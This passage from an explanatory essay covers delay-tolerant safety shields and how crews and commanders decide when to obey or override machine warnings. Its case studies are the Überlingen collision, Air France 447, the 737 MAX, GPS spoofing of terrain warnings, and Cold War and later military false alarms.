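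An ordinary shield is designed on the assumption that its information about the world is current. A delay-tolerant shield starts from the last report and computes every state that could have followed, given the actions already sent and anything other people or vehicles might have done. It allows an action only if the machine could still avoid an accident after taking it, whichever of those states the machine is actually in.

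Suppose a warehouse robot drives at 2 metres a second and needs one second and one metre to stop. A person nearby can also walk at 2 metres a second. With current information, the robot has to start braking at least 3 metres from the person, because the two could close that distance while it stops. Every second of delay adds 2 metres, since the person may have walked towards the robot since the last report. If the hall is 20 metres long and the last report put the person in the middle, the robot is never more than 10 metres from that spot, so it can't safely cross the hall at that speed once reports are more than 3.5 seconds old.

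Cano Córdoba and colleagues measured the same effect in a simple computer game, in which a robot collected treasures while a child chased it. They ran 100 games of 2,000 steps for each delay.

| Delay in steps | Treasures collected | Times the shield stepped in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 114.1 |
| 3 | 26.8 | 122.0 |

With three steps of delay, the robot collected 37% less and the shield intervened 34% more often. In a driving simulator, the shields braked earlier as the delay grew, and sometimes switched on and off several times in one approach because the worst case they were guarding against did not happen. The cars avoided collisions in every scenario tested.

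That is a good safety record, but it depends on the shield's assumptions. If reports arrive later than the shield allows for, or a pedestrian runs faster than its model assumes, the guarantee no longer holds. Preparing for longer delays also takes much more computing. Building the shield for two cars at a junction took 13 seconds with one step of delay and 167 with three.

The method also measures each state's controllability, which Cano Córdoba and colleagues define as the longest delay at which the machine can still guarantee safety. A drone can tolerate a longer delay high above open fields than between two buildings. A supervisor who sees the link slowing down could use this measure to move the drone somewhere it can tolerate a longer delay, while commands still get through.

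### When waiting becomes the dangerous choice

When the delay is longer than the current state allows, a shield has no safe action left. Blocking movement may still be the least harmful choice for the warehouse robot, which can stand still, but it could be the worst choice for a car on a level crossing. If the shield stops the car because a pedestrian might have stepped in front of it, the car may still be on the rails when a train comes. Neither stopping nor driving on is certain to be safe, so the supervisor has to compare how likely each is to cause harm and how bad that harm would be.

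A supervisor can wait only so long for a better report. Suppose the delivery drone is drifting towards a power line at 10 metres a second, and a five-second-old report shows it 250 metres away. It is now 200 metres away and will reach the line in 20 seconds. An order takes five seconds to arrive, and the drone needs another six to stop drifting, so the supervisor must send the order within nine seconds. Trying a gentle correction and waiting to see the result would take at least ten. The supervisor should therefore order the drone to stop drifting at once, and make any finer corrections after a report shows that it has stopped.

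If the power line were 2 kilometres away and the drone, drift and delay were the same, the supervisor could try the gentle correction first and still have about three minutes to send a stronger order. Stepping in also prevents less of the harm as the deadline approaches, so a supervisor who keeps waiting for certainty may get it only when an order can no longer help.

Waiting is therefore a good default when the machine tends to settle by itself and the next report will arrive well before the last useful moment to act. Both conditions held much of the time for the tunnel robots, and waiting a few more seconds would have done little harm. Neither holds for the drone near the power line, because the wind keeps pushing it closer and the report that would show whether to step in arrives too late.

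## Doubtful warnings and instruments in the cockpit

An airline crew can have as little time as the supervisor of the drone near the power line, with far more lives at stake. Pilots therefore follow rules that settle much of the choice beforehand, with a different default for each kind of signal. They follow a collision-avoidance instruction at once, even if they doubt it. When airspeed readings disagree, they stop relying on them and fly by other instruments. When an automatic system moves the controls wrongly, they switch it off. Fatal accidents exposed weaknesses in all three rules. A fourth rule, to climb immediately on a terrain warning, is now being weakened by false satellite signals.

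### Collision warnings: follow at once

Most airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS). It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and uses the replies to calculate their distance and how fast they are approaching. If a collision looks possible, it announces the traffic. If the danger continues, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "Climb" or "Descend", usually 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

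Suppose two airliners at the same height are 30 seconds from colliding. Each crew takes five seconds to react and then climbs or descends at 25 feet a second. If both follow TCAS, they pass 1,250 feet apart. If one ignores it and stays level, they pass 625 feet apart. If one descends when it should climb, both aircraft descend at the same rate and still collide. Each crew's safety therefore depends on the other crew following its TCAS instructions.

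On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 carrying mostly children approached each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning on his screen and the main telephone line, so controllers in Karlsruhe who had noticed the danger could not reach him. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructs the last minute before the collision.

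| Seconds before collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 43 | The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend |
| 29 | The controller, who could not see the TCAS instructions, repeated his order |
| 8 | TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people aboard |

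The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. The copilot said that the TCAS instruction was to climb, and the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS but reported their descent only in the last few seconds, and the controller did not register the report.

The Tupolev's crew had some reason to obey the controller. His order came first, and their airline's manual described controllers' instructions as the main protection against collisions and TCAS as an additional aid. Under US rules, pilots were already supposed to follow TCAS when the two conflicted, but the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, didn't cover the point, according to Albright (2012). FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the BFU found the ICAO rules ambiguous,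 so national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently. In January 2001, a similar conflict had almost caused two airliners carrying 677 people to collide over Japan.

The BFU concluded, in a report quoted by FlightGlobal, that the only procedure TCAS allows after an instruction is to follow it. In November 2003, ICAO changed its procedures so that pilots follow a TCAS instruction, called a resolution advisory, even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless the manoeuvre would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller stops trying to change that aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. A later version of TCAS is better at reversing an instruction when the other aircraft is moving the wrong way.

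This rule makes sense even if TCAS is sometimes wrong. TCAS measures the distance between the aircraft about once a second, while a controller's radar picture may be several seconds old. TCAS can also coordinate the two crews faster than a controller can. A needless manoeuvre usually takes an aircraft only a few hundred feet from its assigned height.

Even so, pilots often don't comply properly. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, used radar recordings to study their responses in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022). *What's going on up there?*, by Drozdowski and Michalski, gives the main results from nine million flight hours. Pilots followed 38% of the instructions, and in 58% of cases they flew the opposite way or did not follow. Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the instruction, but pilots were still flying almost a third of the instructions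 incorrectly.

The improvement suggests that many pilots were slow rather than unwilling, though radar can't show what happened in the cockpit. The study also didn't establish how much danger the errors caused. According to FlightGlobal, EUROCONTROL found several cases in which a wrong response left much less vertical distance between aircraft, but too few for a statistically significant conclusion. Pilots' and controllers' associations still called the trend alarming.

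Training and automation are both remedies. Airbus describes a function that helps crews fly the manoeuvre through the autopilot or the guidance on their displays, which shortens the delay between instruction and response. A second function reduces the number of instructions in congested airspace, so pilots receive fewer needless instructions to doubt.

### Disagreeing airspeeds: distrust and fall back

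An aircraft measures its airspeed with pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. Airliners usually have three, but ice can block them all at once, and then relying on the majority reading is useless. Pilots may fly too fast if they respond to a false low reading by speeding up or lowering the nose, and the aircraft may stall if they slow down in response to a false high one. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift.

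The remedy works because an aircraft of a given weight and configuration settles at a predictable speed when its pitch (how far the nose points up) and engine thrust stay fixed. Gyroscopes measure pitch, and ice in the probes doesn't affect them. On an Airbus A330 flying above 10,000 feet, the memorised settings were 5 degrees nose-up and climb thrust, with the autopilot, automatic thrust and guidance bars off. Once the aircraft was safe, the crew would level off and look up more exact settings in a table.

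Stepping in this way does little harm if the crew is wrong about the probes. The aircraft may drift somewhat from its ideal speed or height, but it keeps flying while the crew compares the instruments.

Air France flight 447, an A330 with 228 people aboard, was crossing the Atlantic at 35,000 feet on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked its probes. The captain was resting and two copilots were at the controls. France's accident investigators set out the sequence in BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012):

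- At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, and automatic thrust soon followed. The copilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and a stall warning sounded briefly. The aircraft began climbing, at up to 7,000 feet a minute.
- At 2:10:51 the stall warning started again. The copilots applied full thrust but kept the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, stalled and began to fall.
- At about 2:11:40 the captain returned. Within seconds, every measured airspeed became invalid and the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled.
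- During the descent the pilot flying made some nose-down inputs. Valid speeds came back, and so did the warning.
- At 2:14:28 the aircraft hit the sea with its nose still pointing up. Everyone aboard died.

The warning stopped because of a check on the sensors. Small vanes on the fuselage measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, and they need enough airflow to line up properly. The computers therefore rejected the vanes' readings when the measured speed was below 60 knots, which makes sense for an aircraft rolling slowly along the ground. In the stall, air reached the airspeed probes at such a steep angle that they measured less than 60 knots. Lowering the nose raised the measured speed above 60 knots again, and the stall warning restarted.

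The stall warning therefore sounded when the crew began to respond correctly and went silent when they stopped doing so. Inagaki and Ikebe's analysis of safety displays examined the same kind of ambiguous silence. After the accident, the BEA recommended reviewing how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds, according to *Flying*.

The Flight Safety Foundation notes that the copilots recognised the loss of reliable airspeed but did not carry out the procedure for it. They may have thought the stall warnings were false, or taken the shaking of the aircraft for a sign of excessive speed. The crew had good reason to distrust the airspeed readings, and doubting a warning after other instruments have failed is understandable. But the stall warning depended mainly on the vanes, which the ice had not disabled.

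The original fault was also short. The left-hand airspeed display was invalid for 29 seconds, and the standby instrument disagreed with it for a little less than a minute. If the crew had kept roughly the same pitch and thrust, the aircraft would probably have flown on until the readings recovered. But they had not trained for this failure at high altitude, where the range of safe speeds is narrow, and a fallback procedure that is only written in a manual is of little use in the first ten seconds.

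### Automation acting on a bad sensor: override

Both Boeing 737 MAX accidents began with a false angle-of-attack reading. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. Together, the accidents killed 346 people, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *A Gap*.

Boeing had added software called MCAS to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s when its nose was high. If the angle of attack was too steep, MCAS tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. Each MAX had two sensors for that angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights the active sensor gave readings that were far too high, so MCAS pushed the nose down though the real angle was normal. The pilots could reverse the movement with a switch on the control column, but MCAS could start again a few seconds after they released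 it.

Pilots were expected by default to override a tail that moved by itself. Under an existing 737 procedure for a runaway stabiliser, they cut the power to the motor that moves the tail and then adjusted the tail with a hand wheel. The day before the first accident, a different Lion Air crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, cut the power to the motor and reached Jakarta safely. They had an extra pilot in the cockpit, who could look for the cause without having to fly.

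The warnings and readings the crews received did not point clearly to that procedure. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall. His airspeed and altitude readings differed from the copilot's, which normally calls for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. The alert that should have shown a disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft. Boeing's pilot manuals did not explain MCAS before the first accident. Like the lightning strike on Apollo 12, one bad sensor had produced what looked like several problems. Only one of the possible procedures would have stopped the tail from moving.

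NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) criticises Boeing's safety assessment for assuming that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement of the tail and correct it immediately. Boeing's simulator tests moved the tail without simulating a faulty sensor, so the test pilots did not also face a shaking control column and disagreeing displays. Aerospace America quotes the NTSB's conclusion that the combined alerts "did not trigger the accident pilots to immediately perform" the correct procedure.

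Reaction time mattered a great deal because MCAS could move the tail by about 0.27 degrees a second, up to 2.5 degrees at a time. A pilot who reacted after four seconds would have to reverse about 1.1 degrees, while one who took ten seconds would have to reverse the full 2.5, and a second activation could double that. A US House committee reported in 2020 that official guidance assumed pilots would react within four seconds, but that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than ten and judged the result catastrophic.

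According to Koenig and Krisher in *Safety board*, Boeing held that pilots should have been able to diagnose the fault quickly and use the long-standing procedure. The crew on the day before the first accident showed that this was possible. But knowing the procedure was not enough to save the Ethiopian crew, who cut the power to the motor too late. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made the hand wheel, which they needed for the second half of the procedure, extremely hard to turn. They apparently switched the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft dived into the ground.

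The NTSB made seven recommendations, including that manufacturers test how pilots respond when all the alerts from a failure occur together. Boeing also changed MCAS before the FAA, the US regulator, let the MAX fly again in November 2020. The system now compares both sensors and stays off for the rest of the flight if they disagree by too much. It acts only once for each episode of high angle of attack, and it cannot move the tail further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the column. The sensor-disagreement alert now works on every aircraft, and pilots train for the failure in a simulator. Safety now depends less on a fast diagnosis, because a crew that reacts slowly can still control the aircraft.

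### Satellite interference and the false "Pull up"

When an airliner gets too close to the ground, its terrain warning system calls "Pull up". The standard response is to apply maximum thrust at once, disconnect the autopilot and climb, according to *Assessment of pilot response to EGPWS guidance material*, from the airline trade association IATA. In a database described by the Flight Safety Foundation, the most common response time for several types of terrain warning was two seconds.

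Part of the terrain warning system uses a radio altimeter, which measures the height above the ground directly below but can't detect a mountain ahead. Newer systems therefore compare the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map. IFALPA (2025), the international pilots' federation, explains that this look-ahead function takes its position directly from the satellite receiver. If someone spoofs the receiver, the software checks the map in the wrong place. It may then sound a "Pull up" warning over flat ground, or give no warning as the aircraft approaches a mountain.

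Interference with satellite navigation has become common. IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) reports 28.1 GPS signal losses per 1,000 flights in 2021, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. *GNSS RFI*, a Boeing presentation (Murphy, 2026), reports a much higher rate among 886 long-haul Boeing aircraft that recorded interference automatically. These aircraft made 305,510 flights, mostly between June 2024 and May 2025, and about 30% of the flights (90,532) had at least one symptom of interference. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because Boeing also counted wrong positions and times, and it monitored only two types of aircraft.

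In Boeing's data, 72% of the affected flights lost signals and 19% had position errors. Position errors, which are more dangerous for the terrain warning, occurred on about one flight in 18. Most receivers recovered, but about 8% of the affected flights (about 7,200) still had symptoms at landing. Neither source gives a rate for false terrain warnings, so an airline can't use these figures to calculate how likely a particular warning is to be true.

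A false "Pull up" warning is much harder to dismiss near the ground in poor visibility than at high altitude. In March 2024 an American Airlines captain, Dan Carey, heard one at 32,000 feet over Pakistan, according to Tong and Churchill (2024). He could dismiss it because he was flying higher than Mount Everest. In December 2024 the crew of an Azerbaijan Airlines jet lost GPS, reported "Pull up" warnings near Grozny, and failed twice to land there in fog. The aircraft later crashed in Kazakhstan, killing at least 38 people. Hunt (2026), in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, reports that Russia's president has attributed the crash to Russian air-defence missiles, so GPS interference was not its main cause. Two specialists whom Hunt interviewed believe the interference kept the aircraft from landing earlier.

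Obeying a false warning can be dangerous as well. In *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) warns that some crews have responded with rapid climbs that they had not coordinated with controllers. It adds that a terrain warning takes priority over traffic alerts, so a crew climbing in response to a false terrain warning may miss an alert about a nearby aircraft. According to Murphy, a European task force regards these false warnings as the most severe threat in the cockpit from satellite interference.

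### Why a crew can't simply learn to ignore it

Some pilots now get false terrain warnings regularly. Ron Hay, the president of IFALPA, told Hunt that the warnings were becoming normal and that he feared pilots would lose trust in critical safety systems. According to the FAA's 2026 guide to interference, lost trust "can be difficult to regain". RNT Foundation's summary of the guide, *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026), also lists delayed or inaccurate responses to alerts among the possible effects. This is the cry-wolf effect, with the added difficulty that someone outside the aircraft keeps causing the false alarms.

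The formula for the intervention threshold helps show when discounting a warning would be a mistake. Suppose that crews flying below the safe altitude in some mountainous region get 20 terrain warnings a year, and one is true. Each warning then has a 5% probability of being true. If spoofing adds 1,980 false warnings a year, that probability falls to 0.05%, and a pilot could fly there for a whole career without getting a true warning.

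If one needless climb in 10,000 led to a collision as bad as hitting the mountain, and needless climbs did no other harm, the threshold for obeying a warning would be about a 0.01% chance that it was true. Crews should then still obey every warning, although only 1 in 2,000 (0.05%) is true. If one needless climb in 1,000 led to a collision, the threshold would rise to about 0.1%, and crews would do better to check first. The right response therefore depends partly on how crowded the sky is.

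Pilots can often rule out a terrain warning from height alone, without any calculation. If the aircraft is certainly above all the terrain in the region, there is nothing to avoid, however often the warning sounds. The crew can check this using the pressure altimeter, which doesn't use satellites, and a position confirmed by ground beacons or controllers' radar. In daylight and clear weather, procedures have also long allowed pilots to treat a terrain warning as a caution if they can see that there is no obstacle. Neither check is possible below the safe altitude in cloud.

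If their airline's procedures allow it, pilots can also switch off the look-ahead function while cruising through an affected area. This stops the false alarms, but they must remember to switch the function back on before descending. They also need to know whether the receiver has recovered. IATA found that recovery often takes more than 30 minutes, so an aircraft may begin its approach well outside the jammed area with the wrong position still in its systems.

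Official guidance focuses on preparing crews before they need to decide. EASA recommends that they check their position against ground-based navigation aids and satellite time against another clock. IATA recommends confirming the aircraft's location with air traffic control before troubleshooting. The FAA updated its guide in March 2026 with more signs of interference, including clock shifts and false terrain warnings, according to AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release*. A crew that has already noticed a clock jump has some evidence about whether to trust a later "Pull up" warning.

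Such checks help only if they use a different source. If a crew compares the terrain display with a moving map, both may be using the same false satellite position. IATA also wants controllers to have a minimum-altitude warning that uses the pressure altitude from the aircraft's transponder, which gives crews a second warning that doesn't depend on satellites. For the longer term, Murphy lists updates to the terrain warning systems, receivers that can authenticate satellite signals and antennas that are harder to jam.

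### Which signals to obey and which to check

| Signal | Time to act | Independent evidence | Likely cost of a needless response | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision instruction | 15–35 seconds | Little that is quicker or better | A few hundred feet of height | Follow at once |
| Disagreeing airspeeds | Seconds to set pitch and thrust, then minutes | Gyroscopes and engine instruments | Small drift in speed or height | Distrust and fall back |
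| Tail moving by itself | Seconds | The movement of the trim wheel and the force on the column | More work by hand | Override |
| Terrain warning low in cloud | About 30 seconds or less | Radio altimeter, but only for the ground below | A climb that may conflict with other traffic | Follow at once |
| Terrain warning far above all terrain | Ample | Pressure altimeter, radar, ground beacons | As above | Check |

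A short deadline favours a fixed response, but that response can be either to follow the system or to switch it off. Crews have only seconds to respond to a TCAS instruction to climb, so they follow it. They have just as little time when the tail's stabiliser moves by itself, but then they switch off the system moving it. TCAS has measured the other aircraft directly and coordinated with it, so the crew rarely has better information to check it against. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the faulty software relied on one sensor, and the pilots had other evidence that the nose was not too high.

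A stall warning can be true or false. The Air France crew did not act on a true one, while on the Lion Air flight a false reading made the control column shake, warning of a stall, almost throughout the flight. If the Lion Air pilots had responded by lowering the nose, they would have added to the nose-down push already coming from MCAS. The airspeed readings were in doubt on both flights, so the warning alone could not establish whether the aircraft was stalled. Pitch, thrust and the rate of climb or descent could have helped. An aircraft falling at 10,000 feet a minute with its nose up and its engines at high power is almost certainly stalled, while one climbing normally at an ordinary pitch and thrust probably isn't.

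A default response also has to change when the sensors behind it are no longer independent. Crews learned to obey terrain warnings immediately in the years when satellite positions were nearly always right. In spoofed airspace, the same warning is weaker evidence of terrain, but a crew low in cloud still has no time to find out what caused it. EASA asks air traffic services to review regularly whether the distances between aircraft in affected areas are still adequate. Controllers can make obeying the warning safer by spacing aircraft more widely, because a needless climb is then less likely to end near another aircraft. The crew can then pull up first and investigate once the aircraft is at a safe height.

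## Doubtful tracks and warnings in military command

In military command, the machine often only reports a threat, and people decide what to do about it. Trusting the machine then means treating the threat as real, which can be the more violent choice. An airline crew that obeys a false terrain warning usually just climbs higher than it needed to, but a missile crew that obeys a false warning may shoot down an airliner. A government that obeys one may start a nuclear war, though ignoring a true warning can be just as bad.

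### Exercise data on live screens, 1979

NORAD, the US and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, receives data from satellites that detect the heat of missile engines and from radars that track missiles in flight. In 1979 it sent its analysis to three other command posts, at the Pentagon, at a backup site in Maryland, and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the satellites and one type of radar also sent data directly to all three. Officers there could therefore compare NORAD's analysis with data that had not passed through NORAD.

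On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet missile attack because a test scenario had got into the live system. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. Wright (2015) writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the display had all the signs of an attack meant to destroy command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. An officer judging only by how realistic the display looked would have believed it.

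Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded a memo from the defense secretary, Harold Brown, explaining to President Carter how officers had recognised the error. Within a minute, officials at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the evidence was inconsistent with a real attack, because the satellites were working normally but showed no launches, and the radars had detected none of the 200 or more submarine-launched missiles on NORAD's display. A conference of the command posts judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

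NORAD launched ten fighters, and the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war took off without him, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Brown wrote that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. The default was therefore to take some defensive precautions on the warning alone, but to require confirmation from separate sensors before doing anything with nuclear weapons.

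Brown concluded that the system had corrected its own errors. He was defending a system he was responsible for, but the test data never reached the direct feeds, which supports his conclusion. His account of the cause had less support. He told Carter that new rules for connecting the test computer had eliminated the risk of a repeat, but NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

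Separate sensors help only if their data arrives in time. Robert Gates, who later became CIA director, recounts in his memoirs that William Odom, a military aide, woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles. Odom then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski knew that President Carter would have three to seven minutes to decide whether to retaliate. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, but *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction from declassified documents, links it to a false alarm the following June. A submarine near the coast would leave even less time to check. After another false warning, of a launch off Oregon, Odom said he had wondered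 how to use the remaining "four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*.

### A faulty chip, 1980

NORAD constantly sent filler messages to the other command posts to test the lines, much as a ground station sends a heartbeat to a drone. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random. Officers at NORAD could not see the error because they had no display of what the other posts were receiving.

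The documents differ by a minute or so in places, but *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* gives roughly this sequence for 3 June, in US Eastern time:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later 200 |
| 2:27 | SAC's duty controller sent bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reported that no sensor had detected a launch |
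| 2:29 | The crews received orders to stop the engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer called a conference of the command posts |
| 2:49 | He raised it to a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior officers |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
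| 2:57 | The conference ended, and SAC ended its alert a minute later |

Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts recognised the data as false within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were receiving different numbers. At one point a screen showed 220 missiles as having already landed.

The duty officer's reason for escalating the conference at 2:49 is less clear. The senators write that he did so to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. According to the 2023 reconstruction, this explanation is too generous, because the officers could have ended the incident much earlier. The reconstruction suggests that they relied on their checklists, which had no option for reporting that they distrusted the display and did not know why it was behaving oddly.

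SAC's order to start the engines is easier to defend. It was reversible, and a real attack would have left the bombers only a few minutes to escape. If losing them on the ground would be 100,000 times as bad as starting the engines needlessly, the intervention threshold is about a 0.001% chance of attack, so even a very doubtful warning would justify the order. The same warning could not justify a nuclear strike, which is irreversible. Hart and Goldwater called SAC's order prudent for similar reasons.

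The calculation leaves out how the other side might react. According to the National Security Archive, journalists asked whether Soviet officers who detected an American alert might raise their own, and a US defense official could not assure them that this wouldn't happen. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that the same false alarms could have been more dangerous during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. Raising an alert as a precaution may also carry more risk when both sides expect war.

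On 6 June the false numbers returned while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The command posts ended their conference four minutes after the first false display, compared with 32 minutes on 3 June. But SAC again sent its crews to start their engines, and it ended its alert only after 17 minutes. Its officers now had strong evidence that the display was faulty, but the rule required them to respond to any sign of attack. SAC then changed the rule so that, under most conditions, the duty officer first compared NORAD's figures with data directly from the sensors. NORAD also gave the filler messages a different format and installed a display of its outgoing messages.

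The senators also worried about the opposite error, failing to respond to a real attack. They asked whether officers busy tracing false data could have dealt with an attack that came straight afterwards. An enemy could cause such confusion by planting false data before attacking.

Rules that leave less time for checking make all these errors more dangerous. In 1979 the US war plan had a new option to launch missiles while under attack. Odom objected that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that the missiles were under attack, according to the National Security Archive (2019).

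### Petrov's judgement, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from a new network of Soviet satellites. The computer reported an American missile launch, then four more, and rated the warning's reliability as "highest". Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001), in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, think the likely cause was sunlight reflecting off high clouds above a missile base in Montana when the sun, the base and the satellite were in line. In their account, the satellite's sensor detected real light, which the software misidentified as missile exhaust.

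Petrov's instructions favoured trusting the computer. He told BBC News (*Stanislav Petrov*, 2013) that the protocol based the decision on the computer's readouts and that commanders needed to hear of a strike without delay. In less than five minutes he judged the warning false and reported a malfunction to army headquarters. He was never certain that it was false, and thirty years later he said the odds had been 50-50.

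He gave several reasons over the years:

- He expected an American attack to involve far more than five missiles.
- He knew that the system had flaws.
- The warning had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks, which seemed too good to be true in the conditions that night.
- Other operators told him that they had registered no missiles.

The small number of missiles was good evidence of a false alarm, because a fault could easily produce five apparent launches, while an all-out attack would probably involve hundreds. The value of Petrov's last reason, that radar operators had seen no missiles, depends on which operators he meant. BBC News calls them satellite radar operators, while Physics Today refers to ground-based radar. Soviet ground radars could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon, about 15 minutes before impact. In the few minutes Petrov had to decide, those radars would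 have shown nothing even if missiles were coming, so the lack of detections was not yet evidence of a false alarm.

The radars also help to justify Petrov's choice because they would have detected a real attack later, with up to 15 minutes left. By dismissing the satellite warning, he risked losing about half of the warning time, but the radars could still have corrected his mistake. Confirming a false attack might have pushed Soviet leaders towards starting a war. Even if the odds of a real attack were 50-50, waiting for the radars was probably the less harmful choice.

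Accounts differ on how much depended on Petrov. BBC News reports that he decided not to pass the warning on and that retaliation would have been almost certain if he had. Forden and colleagues think the warning may have gone to the General Staff automatically, since Petrov recalled the staff calling him for more information. At least three levels of command stood above his bunker, and Soviet plans then relied on retaliating after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. A satellite warning alone would probably have led to a preliminary order at most, though Petrov could not have been sure of that.

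His superiors praised him at first, then reprimanded him over paperwork and reassigned him, according to RFE/RL. The next year the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite to view the American missile fields from a very different angle, so that sunlight could not cause false readings from both angles at once.

### A correct track and a wrong report, 1988

The captain of the American cruiser USS Vincennes received a wrong account of correct computer data. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civilian and military airfield. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the flight. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the recordings show an airliner climbing steadily on a nearly constant heading. Its transponder was sending a Mode III code, which both civilian and military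 aircraft use, but people in the ship's command centre reported a Mode II code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

The crew also concluded that the aircraft was descending, possibly to attack. Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes to decide. He ordered two missiles fired, and they destroyed the airliner nine miles away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. All 290 people aboard died.

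The errors also reached the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares the first account from Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, with the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry.

| | Crowe's first account | Fogarty's inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | More than 500 mph | 400–475 mph |
| Height | 7,000–9,000 feet and diving | 10,000 feet and climbing |
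| Route | Outside the usual air corridor | Within the corridor |

Reading two heights from the screen ten seconds apart would have exposed the most damaging error, because an airliner climbing at 2,000 feet a minute gains more than 300 feet in that time. The frigate USS Sides, which was tracking the same aircraft, identified it as non-hostile only seconds before the Vincennes fired.

The inquiry attributed much of the error to stress. Crowe said that Rogers never received the clear evidence he thought he needed to establish that the aircraft had not come to join the fight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. By that account, Rogers treated the aircraft as hostile unless evidence showed otherwise. The same article reports that the inquiry faulted one officer for not verifying information he passed to Rogers. But a memo in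 the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) directed the regional commander to withdraw an administrative censure that the commander had reported.

### Friendly aircraft labelled as missiles, 2003

Fox News reported that the Patriot air-defence system shot down one American and one British fighter during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, found that the system had classified one as a ballistic missile and the other as a missile that homes in on radars. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy one.

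The panel found three main weaknesses. Mode IV, which identifies friendly aircraft by sending a coded radio query they should answer, performed very poorly. Exercises had already exposed its failures, so a missing answer was weak evidence of an enemy. Patriot batteries also had poor connections with other radars and command posts, which left some crews with little else to check. Finally, operators had been trained to trust Patriot's software and mostly ran the system automatically.

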